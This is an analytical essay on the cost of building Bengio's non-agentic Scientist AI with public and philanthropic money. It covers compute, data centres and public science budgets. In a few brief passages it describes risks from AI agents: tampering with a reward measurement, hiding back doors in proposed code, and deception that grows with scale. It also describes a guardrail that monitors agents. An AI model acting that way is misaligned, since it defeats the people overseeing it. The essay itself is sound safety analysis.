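# Whether public and philanthropic funding can build frontier-scale non-agentic AI

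## What would a publicly funded non-agentic AI be, and what counts as frontier scale?

Non-agentic AI answers questions or estimates probabilities, with no goals of its own and no ability to act on the world unprompted. Its best-known advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it. He thinks such a system would be much safer than an AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks by itself. The leading companies, however, want to sell agents, because agents do work that a customer with only a predictor would still have to do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) noted that private capital supplies the vast majority of investment in AI research and development, and that competition between companies and between countries favours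 ever more autonomous systems. Non-agentic AI has no obvious commercial buyer, so Bengio has turned to donors and governments. How much money they would have to provide depends on what exactly is being built and how close it must come to the leading commercial systems.

### Models, training and compute

A model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the function does well on some objective. Developers first train the language models behind today's chatbots to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They then turn this text predictor into an assistant or an agent through post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the outcome, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some developers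 then publish the parameters so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Such a model is called open-weight, though the data and code used to build it may stay private.

Engineers measure training compute as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a model's final training run. This figure leaves out research compute, the large amount that laboratories also use for experiments, failed runs and generating data. Public bodies usually grant compute in GPU-hours instead. A GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour, and the number of FLOP it provides depends on the chip. A processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A hundred million GPU-hours on such chips comes to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and would keep about 11,400 of them running continuously for a year.

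Seven European governments are considering exactly that amount, every year for five years, for a joint laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. According to the same report, the value of those hours depends on the machines and on whether the laboratory can group enough processors for its most demanding experiments. A large training run needs thousands of processors working closely together, so the same number of hours spread over small clusters would not support one.

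### An agent and a predictor

Suppose a chemist wants a reaction to yield more of a drug compound and asks a predictor whether switching the solvent to ethanol would bring the yield above 80%. The predictor returns a probability, say 0.35, perhaps with the reasons for it (for example, an intermediate product dissolves poorly in ethanol). It then stops, and the chemist decides what to do.

An agent with the same question and the right tools can search the literature, write a protocol, book time on a laboratory robot and read the result. It can then change the temperature and try again until the yield passes 80% or the budget runs out. This usually makes it more useful than the non-agentic system. But training has shaped the agent's actions according to their results, and if the reward depends on the measured yield, the agent can also get the reward by tampering with the measurement.

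Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to the system) and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to assign accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers gave double weight to one class. They claim that loss of human control requires all three ingredients, so removing any one would deal with most of the danger. Their own design removes goal-directedness and limits affordances to reporting probabilities, but keeps intelligence.

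A user can easily turn a non-agentic predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out each answer and feeding back the results. Whether a system is non-agentic therefore depends on both its training and how people run it.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's design, Scientist AI, has one part that proposes explanations of the world and another that turns them into probabilities. In the 2025 version a "world model" generates theories T to account for the data D. Each theory gets a weight, P(T | D), proportional to how well it predicts the data multiplied by a prior that favours brevity: every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits cost a factor of 1,024. An "inference machine" then answers a question x by averaging over the theories:

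P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) × P(T | D)

If two equally weighted theories put the chance of harm from an action at 90% and 2%, the answer is 46%. An ordinary network might have settled on either theory and reported it with confidence. No computer can list all possible theories, so a neural network has to learn to approximate this weighted average. The newest outline, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides the work slightly differently. An Explainer suggests intermediate statements, much as a proof sketch helps a mathematician judge a conjecture, and a Predictor scores them and averages over them.

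The other half of the idea concerns training. Engineers would first rewrite the data so that most sources appear in the form "someone claimed x", with author and date, and would reserve plain factual statements for things like direct measurements, proven results and hypotheses still to be judged. A web page calling a drug safe then counts as evidence that somebody called it safe. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, compares the result to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. Training also never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. The objective depends only on a fixed dataset and the prior, which rules out reinforcement learning aimed at outcomes in the world. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, and their paper gives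 requirements for the rewriting step but no finished algorithm. In 2025 they also acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying inference methods only on specialised theories short enough for a small network to generate. A funder would first pay to find out whether the method works at scale, and only later for a large training run.

### Three uses, three budgets

Non-agentic AI has three proposed uses: as a guardrail for AI agents, a tool for scientists, and an aid to building safer advanced AI. These uses may differ in cost.

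LawZero plans to build the guardrail first, with first working products due in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The guardrail would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would take the cheaper route of fine-tuning an existing language model (training it a little further for this purpose). In the long term, they want to train a system from scratch, which is more expensive, because a model first trained to imitate people may have absorbed human goals. They also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it watches, so guarding a frontier agent would take a frontier-level guardrail. This is also the use with the most plausible paying customers. SiliconANGLE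 (2025) reported that LawZero expects organisations to use its technology to keep their own agents reliable, so "no obvious buyer" may be too strong.

As a tool for science, the system would hold several competing theories at once and propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. Most research stays within one domain, and the authors think narrow models might suffice for now, citing AI's success in predicting how proteins fold. A narrow model could be far cheaper than a general one. But they add that where a problem calls for broader creativity, engineers might distil the narrow model from a more powerful general one. The general model would then need funding too.

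The last and most ambitious use is to ask a Scientist AI whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how. Researchers could trust its answer more than that of an untrustworthy agent, which might propose code with a hidden back door. A small or narrow model seems unlikely to help much here, so this use presumably needs the largest budget of the three and has the returns that are hardest to estimate.

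### Four meanings of "frontier-scale"

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Officials use the word more loosely. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge invited proposals for a model with more than 400 billion parameters. A project can meet that criterion and still be far behind the leaders, because parameter count measures only a model's size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment of text, so a 400-billion-parameter model needs 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP on a trillion fragments and ten times that on ten trillion. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* reports that the winning consortium, EUROPA, plans a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters on any given fragment and so needs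 less compute than these figures.

"Frontier-scale" can refer to at least four different goals. The simplest, which is also the strict sense of the term, is to train a model with compute within a stated factor, such as ten, of what the leading laboratories use at the same date. Outsiders can check whether a project has met this goal if the laboratories disclose their figures. But compute is only an input, and a laboratory can use the same amount with worse data or methods and get a worse model.

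A guardrail must be as capable as the leading AI systems. Comparing a non-agentic system with them takes some care, because many current tests score how well a model completes tasks by acting. A fair test of a predictor would measure how accurate its forecasts are, how well it answers scientific questions, or how often it recognises a harmful plan.

A project might instead accept a fixed lag, reaching each capability a year or two after it first appears at the frontier. It would still need a growing budget. Suppose the leaders multiply their training compute by four every year. A laboratory that repeats their runs one year late needs a quarter of their current compute, and next year it needs four times as much as this year. A flat grant of GPU-hours falls behind by a factor of four each year, before counting gains from faster chips and better methods.

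The last goal is to lead in one field of science. The French company Mistral and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, plan a "Large Physics Model" trained on billions of simulated particle collisions, according to TVN24's *Europejskie partnerstwo AI. W planach "wielki model fizyczny"*. It would replace some of the specialised algorithms that now reconstruct and identify particles. The partners gave no budget or timetable. CERN has about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of experimental data. A project like this might lead its field with much less compute than a general frontier model needs. The physics model would not help judge whether a software agent is about to do something harmful.

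### Who could pay

Philanthropists can move quickly and back an idea that is years from a product. LawZero began with donations from the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, and LawZero (2025) said its non-profit form would insulate it from market and government pressures. The difficulty is the amount of money. LawZero launched with $30 million, which was expected to support a staff of 15 for about 18 months. Donors may also earmark what they give, as the Gates Foundation did with a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms that LawZero (2025) announced in August 2025. A laboratory may also come to depend on one donor. FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco that builds AI for science, names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as its primary funder.

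A single state can spend more and for longer, and it can help with sites and electricity. Canada is putting C$150 million into LawZero and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. States also have their own aims. In the announcement by LawZero (2026), ministers from both countries spoke of technological sovereignty, and the plans include computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. LawZero now depends on two governments, although it chose its legal form partly to keep governments at a distance.

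Groups of states can pool machines that no member would build alone. The European Union is mobilising around €30 billion for seven very large AI computing centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. But many users share pooled machines. EUROPA's prize is at most 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputer network, for one year. In return, the consortium must cover all 24 official EU languages. Agreement is also slow, because each country in the European Future AI Initiative has to follow its own national procedures before it joins the consortium that will hold the computing time. The founders have not said how they will divide the hours.

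Companies often donate processor time, cloud credit or engineers' help instead of money. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA but did not state the amount. The European initiative expects €800 million over five years from its private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. That figure combines cash, compute and engineering support, and Libnanews found no breakdown of it. The mix matters because a laboratory cannot pay salaries with processor time, and a donated GPU-hour has no fixed price that an outsider could check.

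## What does a frontier model cost, set beside public science?

A laboratory can work out what donated GPU-hours would cost to rent. In 2024 an hour on NVIDIA's H100, then the standard AI processor, cost about $2, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development. That price and two facts about the chip are enough to convert GPU-hours into training compute and into money. The result is the cost of one training run, which is what people usually mean by the cost of a model. But the laboratory must also pay for the experiments leading up to the run, for staff and data, and for the use of a very large data centre. Together these cost several times as much as the run.

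### From GPU-hours to money

The conversion needs two lines:

training FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

cost = GPU-hours × price per hour

Here 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and the peak is the chip's speed when it never has to wait. In practice, chips often wait for data from memory or other chips, so a run reaches only a fraction of the peak, called its utilisation. All conversions from here on assume an H100 with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 40% utilisation and a price of $2 an hour. One GPU-hour then gives 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP.

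The 40% utilisation figure is on the generous side. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% for the main training of models from two Chinese companies. They assumed the companies used H800 chips, at prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The H800 has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links to other chips. They assumed even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because much of it consists of generating attempts, which keeps the chips less busy.

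OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, that is 14 million GPU-hours, which would cost $28 million at $2 each. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and similar estimates put its training at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 323 million GPU-hours costing about $650 million. Finishing that training run in 90 days would take some 150,000 H100s.

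| Run | Training FLOP | GPU-hours at 40% utilisation | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at 25% utilisation and $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-sized | 2 × 10^25 | 14 million | $28 million | $67 million |
| Grok-3-sized | 4.6 × 10^26 | 323 million | $650 million | $1.55 billion |

These are the costs of running the same number of operations on rented H100s, not what the companies paid. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, mentions a rumour that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. That is compatible with the table, since OpenAI trained it on older and slower chips. (A developer who only wants GPT-4's abilities can now get them with a much smaller run.)

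Seven European governments are considering 100 million GPU-hours a year, which would be worth about $200 million at the same rate. One year of that compute would cover seven training runs the size of GPT-4's, or a little under a third of one the size of Grok 3's.

### How fast the largest runs grow

In September 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Some of the closed models that companies released in 2026 probably used more compute.

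Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Developers' spending on training grows about 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the growth in compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth in cost over a longer period, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

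If the fivefold trend has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. At the prices above, that would cost $7 billion, or less on newer chips. I would not put much weight on this number for any particular model.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, for example, probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But it probably cost more to develop, because OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

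If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a grant that pays for a whole frontier training run today would pay for 1/150 of one four years from now, though the trend may well slow before then.

### Why one run understates the cost

OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released, according to Denain and Wu. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training text that a model generates), tests of ideas that OpenAI might then drop, and models it never released. A laboratory with $500 million could have repeated those final runs if it had been given the finished training recipe, but it could not have developed the recipe itself.

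The one-tenth share is rough. Epoch AI took the total from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a forecast. It also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some of its research costs over. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion. At the high end, GPT-4.5 alone would have used about a quarter of the year's R&D compute.

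Better evidence came in January 2026, when the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain, and it falls to about 12% without that model. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI. Over the 12 months covered by the estimates, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million.

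A follower's final runs might take a larger share because it can skip many failed experiments by reading what the leaders publish, training on text from their models, or simply learning that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. A laboratory building Scientist AI could copy much of the ordinary engineering, but it would have to do its own experiments on the training objective and the rewriting of the data, because both are new. There seems little reason to expect its final runs to take a much larger share than these companies' did.

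If final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute, a laboratory that mainly produces one Grok-3-sized model in a year needs roughly $3–7 billion of R&D compute, not just the $650 million for the final run. Similarly, if a tenth of the 100 million European GPU-hours went to a final run on H100s, that run would use 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat less than GPT-4's.

### Staff, data and customers

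Epoch AI has also broken down the total spending of three companies. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of 2025, and the figures for the other two come from the Hong Kong filings.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
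| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | (in the row above) | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |

R&D compute is the largest cost at all three. Staff account for between a seventh and a quarter of the total at the two Chinese companies. Salaries at the leading American laboratories are a separate problem for a public employer.

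The table has no row for data because none of the companies reports its cost separately. R&D compute includes the cost of synthetic data, and staff and other costs presumably include cleaning and licences. This makes data the hardest layer to budget for from outside. A laboratory that first has to rewrite its training data into attributed claims, as Bengio and colleagues propose, will also have a data cost that these companies do not.

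A public laboratory could spend less on compute than a company does because it wouldn't have a billion users to serve. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and a public laboratory could avoid most of the compute for serving users. The saving would be smaller for a guardrail, which has to run every time an agent proposes an action. If many companies adopted it, somebody would have to pay for compute in proportion to the number of agents it monitors.

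Commercial spending figures are a misleading guide to what frontier models cost their owners, because customers also bring in money. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. But Anthropic also earned $16.3 billion in revenue over the same six months, and in the second quarter it made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Its customers now pay for its research, whereas a laboratory that sells little would need a funder to cover the entire bill.

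Spending by frontier AI companies is still rising steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Renting or owning the machines

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but not by the hour at $2. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing and infrastructure since the end of 2025, under agreements lasting one to 20 years. It owes at least $114.5 billion of this to Google by 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said the company could go bankrupt if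 its growth came a year later than he had forecast.

Lenders help to finance this spending. One company, set up for the purpose, borrowed $35 billion, largely to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backed most of the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest laboratories now plan infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. Investors accept this because they expect future revenue. A non-agentic laboratory has no comparable revenue to borrow against, so a government would have to guarantee its leases or buy the machines outright.

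A typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to buy outright and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate. Epoch AI has also published a higher figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Construction takes about two years. By comparison, the proposed total budget for a European "CERN for AI" is €31.5 billion.

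In a model by Epoch AI, the total comes to about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, including the cost of capital and spread over the life of the equipment. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. At that ratio, an hour of H100-equivalent computing costs the owner a little over $1 if the chips are always in use and about $2 if they are idle half the time. Ownership therefore saves money only for a laboratory that can keep its machines busy. A 100-megawatt site might cost around $1 billion a year and supply about 800 million GPU-hours, enough for two Grok-3-sized runs and some experiments.

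The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, will put nearly $700 billion into AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. The $40–50 billion a year that one leading laboratory now spends is a fairer comparison for a public project than these totals, which commentators sometimes present as the sum it would have to match. Some of the hyperscalers' money goes into leases, power contracts and maintenance, and Epoch AI has argued that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories.

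### The same sums in public science

Baldi has proposed that governments build an "AI telescope", a data centre larger than any other, where academic scientists could train and study the most powerful models. He compares it with the James Webb Space Telescope and CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which cost about $10 billion each over their lifetimes. The AI telescope would cost over $100 billion, and perhaps $1 trillion if governments ran it for one or two decades. He thinks shared university clusters with budgets of $10–100 million are at least 100 times too small.

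The table's totals for the telescope and the collider come from Baldi. The other science figures are commonly quoted official ones, rounded, and are good enough for comparing orders of magnitude. Each yearly average is the total divided by the number of years.

| Item | Period | Total | Prices | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, whole laboratory | Mid-2020s | n/a | Current | About CHF 1.3 billion ($1.5 billion) |
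| Large Hadron Collider | Construction 1998–2008, still in use | About $10 billion | Mixed years | Under $0.5 billion |
| James Webb Space Telescope | Mid-1990s to launch in 2021, still in use | About $10 billion | Mixed years | Under $0.5 billion |
| ITER, experimental fusion reactor | 2007 to the mid-2030s | Over €20 billion | Mixed years | About €0.8 billion |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | $2.7 billion | 1991 | $0.2 billion |
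| Apollo Moon programme | 1960–1973 | $26 billion, or about $260 billion in 2020 prices | As shown | About $19 billion (2020 prices) |
| US National Science Foundation | Fiscal year 2024 | n/a | 2024 | About $9 billion |
| US National Institutes of Health | Fiscal year 2024 | n/a | 2024 | About $47 billion |
| Grok-3-sized training run | Once | $0.65 billion | 2024 rental price | n/a |
| OpenAI's R&D compute | 2024 | n/a | 2024 | About $5 billion |
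| One-gigawatt data centre | Life of the equipment | $38 billion up front | 2026 | About $8.5 billion |
| OpenAI's compute, all uses | 2026 | n/a | 2026 | About $50 billion |

Baldi expects his project to cost at least ten times as much as the largest previous efforts. That is true for the James Webb telescope and the collider, but the project would cost closer to five times as much as ITER, which is priced at over €20 billion. Apollo cost more than $100 billion in today's money, so the US government has paid for something this large before, but it was racing the Soviet Union and stopped soon after winning.

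A gigawatt data centre has about four times the purchase price of the James Webb telescope. Its cost per year is about 20 times as high, because the telescope's funders spread their payments over a quarter of a century. One such data centre costs about as much each year as the whole National Science Foundation.

Chips also age much faster than colliders. Physicists have used the Large Hadron Collider since 2008 and plan to keep using it into the 2040s. Epoch AI's gigawatt site costs about $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. Even chips that still work lose value, because performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. At that rate, the same money buys about seven times as much performance after five years.

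The compute needed to reach the frontier also keeps growing. The human genome stayed the same length throughout the Human Genome Project, from 1990 to 2003, so every improvement in sequencing made the rest of the work cheaper. Better AI chips help the leading companies at least as much as they help a public laboratory. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and a data centre takes two years to build, a site designed to match today's largest training runs would open when the largest runs used 25 times as much compute.

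This comparison is somewhat unfair to data centres, because their buildings, substations and grid connections last much longer than chips. In Epoch's model, the yearly cost of these durable parts is 13% of their purchase price, against 24% for servers and networks. A government could pay for the durable parts as it pays for a collider and replace the chips from a separate annual budget. Older chips also remain useful for small experiments. But servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, so most of the money would still go on equipment that needs replacing within a few years.

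### What public budgets have matched

Public science funders could easily afford a frontier model's final training run. CERN's annual budget would cover the compute rental for two runs the size of Grok 3's, and many national research agencies could afford one.

R&D compute at OpenAI's 2024 level is harder to fund. The two American agencies in the table spend more than $5 billion a year, but they divide it among thousands of projects. Apollo is the only single project listed that cost more than that per year. A gigawatt data centre costs more than any scientific instrument in the table, and about as much as two average years of Apollo.

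Companies owned 40% of AI supercomputers in 2019 and now own 80%, according to Epoch research described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* Governments lost their lead as the machines became more expensive. Spending on compute has been tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, a rate of growth with no precedent in public science. NASA's spending roughly doubled in 1963, at the height of the Moon race, and began to fall after 1966.

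## Does a non-agentic model need as much compute as an agentic one?

All of these costs come from companies that train agents. A non-agentic model could be cheaper, because it skips the training that teaches a model to act, or more expensive, because it has to search for explanations. Bengio expects little difference. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he said that Scientist AI can use the same raw text as today's language models and whatever network design works best for them. Only the preparation of the text and the training objective would change. He gave no figure, but his two papers describe the training in enough detail for a rough estimate.

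### Preparing the text

Before training starts, software has to rewrite most of the text as attributed claims. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called this step a "truthification pipeline". (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it has actually worked out.)

This step adds compute. An existing language model would do the rewriting in a first version, according to the interview. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token (a word fragment) and two more to write one, while training takes about six. If the rewriting model reads and writes the whole text once, then:

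rewriting compute ÷ training compute = 2/3 × (size of rewriting model ÷ size of trained model)

Rewriting the training text with a model a tenth the size of the new one adds about 7% to the training compute, and using a model of equal size adds 67%. The attributions also lengthen the text. If they make it 10% longer, training on it takes about 10% more compute.

A frontier laboratory could easily rewrite its training text this way, but a small project would find it harder. Deciding who claimed what takes some understanding, so a project training a 10-billion-parameter predictor might want a 100-billion-parameter model to rewrite the text. The rewriting would then take almost seven times as much compute as the training. The project would only have to rewrite the text once, though, since it could use the same text in every later run.

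### Explaining the claims

Much of what people want to know appears in the data only as claims, so training has to connect claims with facts. When a record has the form "A claimed x", the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible reasons for the claim. It can also generate other reasons, such as that A belongs to a group with false beliefs about x. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the statements explain A's claim.

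An ordinary language model learns only from the claim, so this step also adds compute, possibly a lot. Learning from "x is true" as well roughly doubles the work if the two statements are equally long. Bengio and colleagues mention only a "small set" of statements per query, but suppose the Explainer writes three more of the same length. Each of the three takes two operations per parameter and token to write and six to learn from. With the six for learning from "x is true", the added statements take 30 operations, compared with six for the claim itself, so the total is six times what an ordinary model needs. If engineers added these four statements for only one claim in ten, total training compute would rise by half. Training the Explainer would take additional compute.

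The prior favours hypotheses that explain many records at once. Suppose 100 documents report that a compound damages the liver. Stating that fact once might take 40 bits, whereas giving each document its own five-bit explanation would take 500, so the single fact starts with far more weight. The 2026 paper assumes that facts about the world will usually have this advantage, and supports the assumption with informal arguments. Applying the preference takes almost no compute, because it is only a term in the score. Most of the compute is needed to find good hypotheses to score.

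### Covering all the plausible theories

The Bayesian posterior includes every plausible theory, so a network that approximates it can't stop after finding one good theory. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed approximating the posterior with methods such as generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce each theory in proportion to its score. If three theories score 6, 3 and 1, the network should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning that simply maximises the score could produce only the first.

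The network can learn a theory's score only by generating the theory and checking it. Bengio and colleagues compare this to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and they accept that the search may miss some. Much of the time in reinforcement learning also goes to generating attempts and scoring them. A laboratory that gives up reinforcement learning may therefore still have to do much of the same kind of work.

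The 2025 design should need less real data, however. The rules of Go fit on one page, but playing the game well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games that it generated from those rules. Similarly, Scientist AI's world model could generate any number of examples for training the inference machine, so only compute would limit this training, according to the 2025 paper. Most public projects have plenty of text but few processors, so this approach suits them poorly.

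### Giving up reinforcement learning

The ban on rewarding consequences is the one step that clearly saves compute, because it rules out the reinforcement learning that makes models good at acting. The size of the saving varies between developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, took 147,000 GPU-hours on top of the 2.8 million for the model it started from, or about 5% extra. For V3.2, released that December, DeepSeek reported that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, the first pass over text. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pre-training, which would make it about half of the total. The leading laboratories rarely publish this split, and these figures may already be out of date. The saving is larger in GPU-hours than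 in FLOP, since reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy.

Reinforcement learning has also produced much of the recent progress in reasoning. DeepSeek applied it directly to a language model, without first showing the model worked examples. This used a small share of the training compute and raised the model's score on the 2024 problems of an American high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

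It is less clear whether the model learned anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that language models without this training solved at least as many problems as the trained versions when given enough attempts at each one, sometimes hundreds. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give a good answer on its first attempt. Researchers at NVIDIA have since reported that longer training does add new abilities. If Yue and colleagues are mostly right, a predictor could recover some of the ability it loses without reinforcement learning by generating many explanations and scoring them, as the Explainer and Predictor already do, but it would need more compute for each answer.

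Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a predictor can learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next, and can then estimate which action would achieve a given goal. He described this as closer to pre-training than to reinforcement learning, and said pre-training works better. He also thinks that reasoning in separate, checkable statements might make Scientist AI more capable than current models. Learning from records could work where good records exist. But the most useful records probably come from capable agents, which somebody currently has to train with reinforcement learning. The non-agentic laboratory would need less compute only because a company had already used it to train those agents.

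### The cost of an answer

Once trained, the Predictor can answer directly, or it can generate several sets of explanatory statements and average over them. Averaging n independent estimates divides their random error by √n but doesn't reduce any error they share. If a single estimate typically has a random error of 20 percentage points, averaging 16 reduces it to 5 points, and averaging 64 reduces it to 2.5.

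For each decision, a guardrail needs the probability of harm if it allows the action and the probability if it blocks it. If each probability takes 64 sets of explanations, one careful check would take 128. Commercial reasoning models also write a lot of text before they answer, so a single answer from the Predictor may not need much more compute than one of theirs. But the guardrail has to check every action, and that compute is in addition to what training requires.

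### What a small budget would buy

Bengio and colleagues claim that more compute brings the Predictor closer to the correct posterior. Their training objective reaches zero only when the Predictor's answers match the posterior on every query. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues contrasted this with ordinary language models, which they think become more prone to deception as compute grows. Poor data can still make the posterior itself wrong, and more compute does not fix that.

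A project with little compute would get a less accurate predictor and have to leave wider margins for error. Suppose a guardrail should approve only actions with less than a 5% chance of harm. If its estimates may be off by 3 points, it can safely approve only those it scores below 2%. If they may be off by 5 points, it cannot approve anything. A guardrail built with little compute might therefore be safe but block so much that nobody would want to use it. The 2026 paper leaves the relation between compute and error to future work, so a funder cannot use it to calculate how much compute a given margin requires.

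The safety theorem in the same paper depends much less directly on compute. It gives an upper bound on the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor, and the bound applies at every training step:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 turns of conversation with each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 errors happening would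 be 10^-20,000. The theorem does not assume independence. Nobody can compute C or R directly.

If the argument is right, a small project would be unlikely to produce a predictor that schemes against its users. But the theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data or compute, and a small project's predictor would presumably make many of them. A network that answered "50%" to every question would be useless but would still meet the paper's formal definition of indifference to consequences. The guarantee also requires training from scratch, so it would not apply to a project that started from someone else's weights.

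### Experiments so far

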